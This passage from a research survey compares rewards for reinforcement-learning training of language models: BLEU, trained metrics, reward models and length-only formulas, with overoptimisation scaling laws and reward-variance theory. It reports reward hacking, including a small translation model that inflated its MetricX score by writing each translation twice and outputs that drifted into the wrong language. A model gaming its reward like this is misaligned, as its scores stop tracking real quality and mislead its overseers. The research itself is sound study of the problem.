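More recent work has replaced minimum risk training with GRPO. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on about 13,000 translation examples between English and Chinese. The reward was BLEU, the reference-free metric CometKiwi, or the sum of the two. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | BLEU, English–Chinese | CometKiwi, English–Chinese | xCOMET, English–Chinese | BLEU, Chinese–English | CometKiwi, Chinese–English | xCOMET, Chinese–English |
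|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 | 18.2 | 68.3 | 85.0 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 23.6 | 65.4 | 82.1 |
| CometKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 |
| Both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 | 24.0 | 70.8 | 86.2 |

Each metric, when used as the reward, did best at raising its own kind of score. Training on BLEU lowered both trained metrics for Chinese-to-English translation, and training on CometKiwi lowered BLEU in both directions. The mixed reward gave the highest BLEU scores, above those from training on BLEU alone, and did the same for the smaller model with 3 billion parameters. CometKiwi may help early in training, when a translation can improve without matching more of the reference.

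On three language directions outside the training data, the average xCOMET score was 76.6 with the BLEU reward, 82.4 with CometKiwi and 82.0 with both. Feng and colleagues treat xCOMET as independent evidence, but it is closely related to CometKiwi, and Pombal and colleagues showed that choosing by COMET also raised xCOMET scores. The BLEU reward therefore scored worse by the standards of trained metrics, but its effect on translation quality is unknown because no person rated the translations.

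Other developers use rewards of every kind:

| System | Reward |
|---|---|
| Legal translation | chrF |
| Speech translation | chrF++ |
| Omnilingual MT | half chrF++, half MetricX |
| Hunyuan-MT | xCOMET, an LLM judge and overlap of key terms |

For legal translation, *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) uses chrF partly because its scores already lie between 0 and 1. *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (2026) tried BLEU and chrF++ for speech and kept chrF++ after tests on validation data. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, began with an average of chrF++ and BLEU and later replaced BLEU with MetricX. When the training requests were narrow and repetitive, the reward that used only fixed metrics helped only on similar requests, but with more varied data the gains extended to other requests.

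*Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) adds a reward for matching key terms because xCOMET may miss specialised vocabulary. Even with this combined reward, its models tended to repeat themselves late in training. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards for translating documents with markup. Using a version of chrF adapted to such documents as the reward raised COMET scores more than using BLEU did, so the choice of fixed metric also matters.

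Many languages have too few human translations to supply references, which rules out BLEU and chrF as rewards. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter translation model with GRPO on monolingual text, using reference-free MetricX as the reward. The share of output in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. Average spBLEU for translation from seven languages into many others fell from 15.73 to 1.47.

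MetricX scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). In one example, the model translated an English sentence into Korean instead of Chinese, and MetricX still gave it −2.36. Trained metrics showed the same weakness on Egyptian Arabic in the 2025 competition, and training has now made it far worse. The models also paraphrased the source in its own language, left material out or added some.

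A much smaller model learned to raise its MetricX score by writing every translation twice. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and it takes all its inputs as one joined text, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two steps. They first used a language detector to give any output in the wrong language the minimum score of −25. This cut the share of outputs in the wrong language to 4%, but spBLEU reached only 12.38, below the untrained model's score. They then added a score for how completely the words of the source and the translation correspond. With both repairs, spBLEU rose to 18.11 and the translations were close to the references in length.

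They used spBLEU to choose the weight of the word-correspondence score, because training optimises MetricX directly and could inflate its scores. On validation data, increasing the weight from 0 to 20 raised spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but worsened MetricX from −4.38 to −5.27. If they had used MetricX to choose between these weights, they would have left the word-correspondence score out.

Human readers preferred the repaired system to the original model in 51% of English-to-Kannada comparisons and rated the two equal in 39%. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%. These readers did not see translations from the version that would have been chosen using MetricX, so their votes confirm that training helped but not that using spBLEU led to a better choice of weight.

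## Why a less accurate scorer can be a better training signal

BLEURT agrees with human judgments better than BLEU does, yet training on it made some translation systems useless. General research on reinforcement learning offers several explanations, but most of it compares trained reward models with one another, so its results apply to fixed metrics such as BLEU only by analogy.

### How far a scorer can be pushed

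Most researchers cannot afford enough human judgements to track real quality while a generator is optimised for a flawed score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a generator's answers for each smaller model's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

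In best-of-n selection, the small reward model picks one of n answers. To measure how far this moves the output from its starting point, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the answers the new procedure produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n−1)/n. With d for its square root, the change in the gold score follows

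$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d).$$

The coefficient a is the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how quickly further optimisation undoes it. The curve peaks at a height of a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Suppose scorer A has a = 1 and b = 0.2, while scorer B has a = 0.7 and b = 0.05.

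| Answers to choose from | d | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.71 |
| 5 × 10²¹ | 7.00 | −2.80 | 2.45 |

The two scorers tie at d = 2. A peaks at 1.25 soon afterwards, while B keeps improving until it reaches 2.45 at d = 7. A would therefore look better in a short test, but B would look better in a long one. No one can generate enough answers to reach B's peak by selection, but B is already well ahead when selecting from 60,000 answers.

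Reinforcement learning moves the generator much further, and the gold score follows a different curve, d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues found that a single α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell as the models grew. The larger reward models therefore differed from the smaller ones mainly in how long the gold score kept improving during training. They also did better overall, so although the formula allows the crossing curves in the example, this experiment did not produce them.

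Two kinds of error could produce such curves. If a score equals real quality X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, the share of each increase in the score that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

When true quality and the scorer's error have equal variances, half of every increase in score is a real improvement. Noise of this kind slows the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to answers that have become too unlike the reward model's training text for its scores to be reliable.

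A fixed metric could resemble scorer B. BLEU is noisy because good paraphrases lose points, which would lower a. It has no training data for outputs to drift away from, and no single text matches many unrelated references, which might keep b low. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Selecting Reddit summaries with ROUGE made quality peak earlier and lower than selecting them with the reward models. On chatbot requests, BLEU did better than the reward model after the shorter training run and worse after the longer one, the opposite of what we would expect from the example. Overoptimisation explains BLEURT's collapse much better than BLEU's successes.

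Later tests support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fitted about as well as the curve, and Gao and colleagues had found that shape for best-of-n.

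Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data. In their simplified model, real quality is normally distributed over answers with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

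The second term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of N normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain from selection grew almost exactly in line with √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest model. For that model, log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), while √M fitted much worse (0.803).

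A general reward model may have seen few comparisons relevant to a specialised task. This would lower its ceiling and help a fixed metric overtake it, but the logarithm in the bound keeps the effect small. With 100,000 comparisons, cutting p from 1 to 0.001 lowers the bound by only a third. The bound also doesn't apply to BLEU's ceiling, since BLEU gets its information from a reference instead of from comparisons.

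### Scorers that barely separate the answers

A scorer can also fail early in training, by giving nearly the same reward to everything the generator writes. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which for two independently sampled answers y and y′ to the same prompt equals

$$\text{Var}(r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big].$$

The time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount has a proven lower bound proportional to the variance of the scorer's scores to the power −1/3. All else equal, a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the scorer is.

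A stronger result has been proved for a simplified generator that stores a separate number for each answer. Training it with a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slow, while training it with one that ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly can be fast. Training is slow when the accurate scorer gives almost equal rewards to all the answers the generator is likely to write. It is fast when the inaccurate scorer gives a single good answer a far higher reward than the rest, whose order then hardly matters. A perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-n selection, however, because that method uses only the ranking.

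In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B and treated scores from a reward model, ArmoRM, as real quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the answer pairs came from Pythia-2.8B. They made a sixth scorer by dividing ArmoRM's rewards by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which did not change how it ranked the answers to any prompt. The table includes three of the five trained reward models.

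| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy, generator's answers | Accuracy, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken ArmoRM improved real quality much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. One trained reward model beat ArmoRM itself for the first couple of epochs, but with longer training, the gains from the trained models levelled off sooner.

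After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in real quality, while both kinds of accuracy had negative correlations. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six scorers, one of which was deliberately designed to fail. With the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance was weaker, between 0.26 and 0.41 across four versions of the experiment.

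### What standardising the rewards changes

Razin and colleagues put their scorers on a common scale, using one mean and one standard deviation for each scorer. GRPO instead standardises scores within each prompt's group of answers, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) points out that only this method adapts the scale to each prompt. Standardising this way would remove almost all of the difference between ArmoRM and its shrunken copy. In a group of two answers, the size of the gap between the scores has no effect, because the higher-scoring answer always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1.

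Razin and colleagues also trained generators with four public reward models, using GRPO and RLOO, which compares answers to the same prompt without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B, with accuracy measured on its own answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Accuracy | Reward variance | Gain, RLOO | Gain, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 70.0% | 0.405 | 0.176 | 0.131 |
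| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 70.0% | 0.528 | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 70.5% | 0.544 | 0.173 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 63.9% | 0.549 | 0.108 | 0.080 |

The reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain with both RLOO and GRPO, so variance alone is a poor guide when accuracy also differs. RewardBench score is also a poor guide, since the top-scoring model came third with RLOO and last with GRPO. With two small Llama generators, the four GRPO results were close together.

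Reward variance still affects the size of updates under GRPO. For rewards that are simply right or wrong, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation of rewards in its group of answers. If k of G answers are right, that standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G. Four right answers out of eight give 0.50, one gives 0.33, and none or all eight give 0. *MMR1* (2025) also concludes that prompts with higher reward variance guarantee a larger minimum improvement.

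Standardising also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error for GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Suppose a scorer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the real quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.10, real differences account for 96% of the variance in the scores. If quality has a standard deviation of only 0.01, they account for 20%, but GRPO gives both prompts equal weight.

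*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested not dividing by the standard deviation as a remedy. This improved both the quality and the variety of the answers when the rewards were noisy scores from a reward model, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

Noise of this kind could explain why BLEU needs hard requests and why ROUGE-L failed with finished assistants. But a wide spread of scores can't explain why a fixed metric won under GRPO. Similarly, CheXpert F1's high variance can't by itself explain why training with it collapsed.

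### Errors that speed up training

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but some mistakes help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a generator can get stuck on mediocre answers that it already writes often. In the simplest version of the paper's model, training changes each answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

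Suppose a generator writes bad, mediocre and excellent answers with probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. A correct scorer gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, while a harsh one wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0.

| Answer | Probability | Correct reward | Rate of change | Harsh reward | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.60 | 0 | −0.135 | 0 | −0.030 |
| Mediocre | 0.35 | 0.5 | +0.096 | 0 | −0.018 |
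| Excellent | 0.05 | 1 | +0.039 | 1 | +0.048 |

Under the correct scorer, the mediocre answer gains more than twice as fast as the excellent one because it is more common. The harsh scorer removes that competition. Dividing the advantages by a standard deviation wouldn't change which answer gains most, so this argument also applies to GRPO.

The theory assumes that training uses every possible answer, while GRPO uses only a small sample. With eight answers per prompt, about 66% of groups would contain no excellent answer, so the harsh scorer would provide no signal for them. A scorer that gives partial credit would still provide a signal in most of those groups.

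A wrong score has a negligible effect on training when the generator almost never writes that answer, and usually also when the score stays below the average reward. Shang and colleagues built versions of accuracy that account for such differences between errors. These usually predicted the quality of the trained generator better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

BLEU might benefit from this effect if it gives low scores to fluent, vague answers that a reward model scores as acceptable. But it also makes the harmful error of giving low scores to excellent answers worded differently from the reference. The experiments of Shang and colleagues cover reward models and rule-based rewards for checkable tasks, so they don't establish which error is more common with BLEU.

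### Does accuracy predict the trained generator's quality?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the most direct claim that a more accurate reward model can train a worse language model, in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. They used reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, saved at many points in training so that their accuracy varied. For factuality, it ranged from 64% to 77%. On all three qualities, moderately accurate reward models produced the best T5 models.

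The evidence is weak because other reward models, rather than people, graded the final answers. These graders were right on only 69.6% of test cases for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, hardly better than the best reward models in the experiment. Chen and colleagues also looked for the single best result among many combinations of reward model and training length. Chance would often put that result in the middle of the accuracy range, because most of the range lies there.

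They suggest that the most accurate reward models encouraged overfitting, while the ones that worked best for training gave rewards better suited to the task. For relevance and completeness, the models that worked best gave rewards that varied more than those of the most accurate models, as the theory of reward variance predicts, but for factuality their rewards varied less.

Later studies find that accuracy is useful but insufficient. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) asked reward models to pick the one correct answer out of four. Scores on this test correlated strongly with results in best-of-n selection but predicted results in reinforcement learning less well. In reinforcement learning, a reward model could do much worse than its accuracy suggested if it was built from a different family of language models than the generator. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports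 that accuracy on its test of individual users' preferences predicts results in both selection and training better than other benchmarks do. The choice of test questions therefore seems to explain part of the gap between accuracy and results.

In robotics, *RoboReward* (2026) compared learned rewards on simulated tasks and found a strong positive correlation between their accuracy and the performance of the trained robots. It measured accuracy by the average error of the scores, which depends on their spacing as well as their order. A scorer that ranked everything correctly but gave almost equal rewards would do badly on this measure, even though it would do well on ordinary accuracy.

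With chatbots, BLEU came close to the reward models both in agreeing with voters and in training the larger Qwen model, so its results there are not paradoxical.

### Rewarding length alone

A formula can also train a generator well by capturing a single feature that judges like. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything about an answer except its length:

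$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|.$$

The target length L is 156 tokens for questions answered with web sources, 250 for technical questions and 120 for conversation. With a target of 156, a 100-token answer scores 0.64 and a 230-token answer scores 0.53, regardless of content.

They trained Llama-7B models with PPO, using either this formula or an ordinary reward model. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models then compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before PPO. The accuracy figures measure how often a scorer picked the preferred answer in the original data.

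| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy, reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Win rate, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| Win rate, length reward without drift penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |

In conversation, the trained reward model was 17 points more accurate than a fixed length formula that uses no reference, but the two trained about equally good generators.

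Length alone can't explain the judges' choices, though they may favour long answers. On web questions, training with the length reward produced answers averaging 118 tokens that won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers produced an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model also made answers longer but less successful on web questions and in conversation. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the model has to reach the target length with more informative text.

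They also measured how much of the gain in the reward model's score came from length. For web answers, only 2% of the gain remained when comparing answers of similar length. The share was 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions. Balancing the preference data by length helped on technical questions, where the resulting generator wrote shorter answers and beat the ordinary version in 57% of comparisons. It did not help on the other two collections.

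BLEU's brevity penalty and precision may together set a target length, much as this formula does, which could explain part of BLEU's success with base models. A length target can't explain why BLEU-trained answers contained a higher share of supported facts, or why BLEU training led a model to report pneumonia in the correct lung.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to training changed the trade-off between quality and drift, but did not prevent the eventual decline in quality from overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models allowed to drift less, relied more on length.
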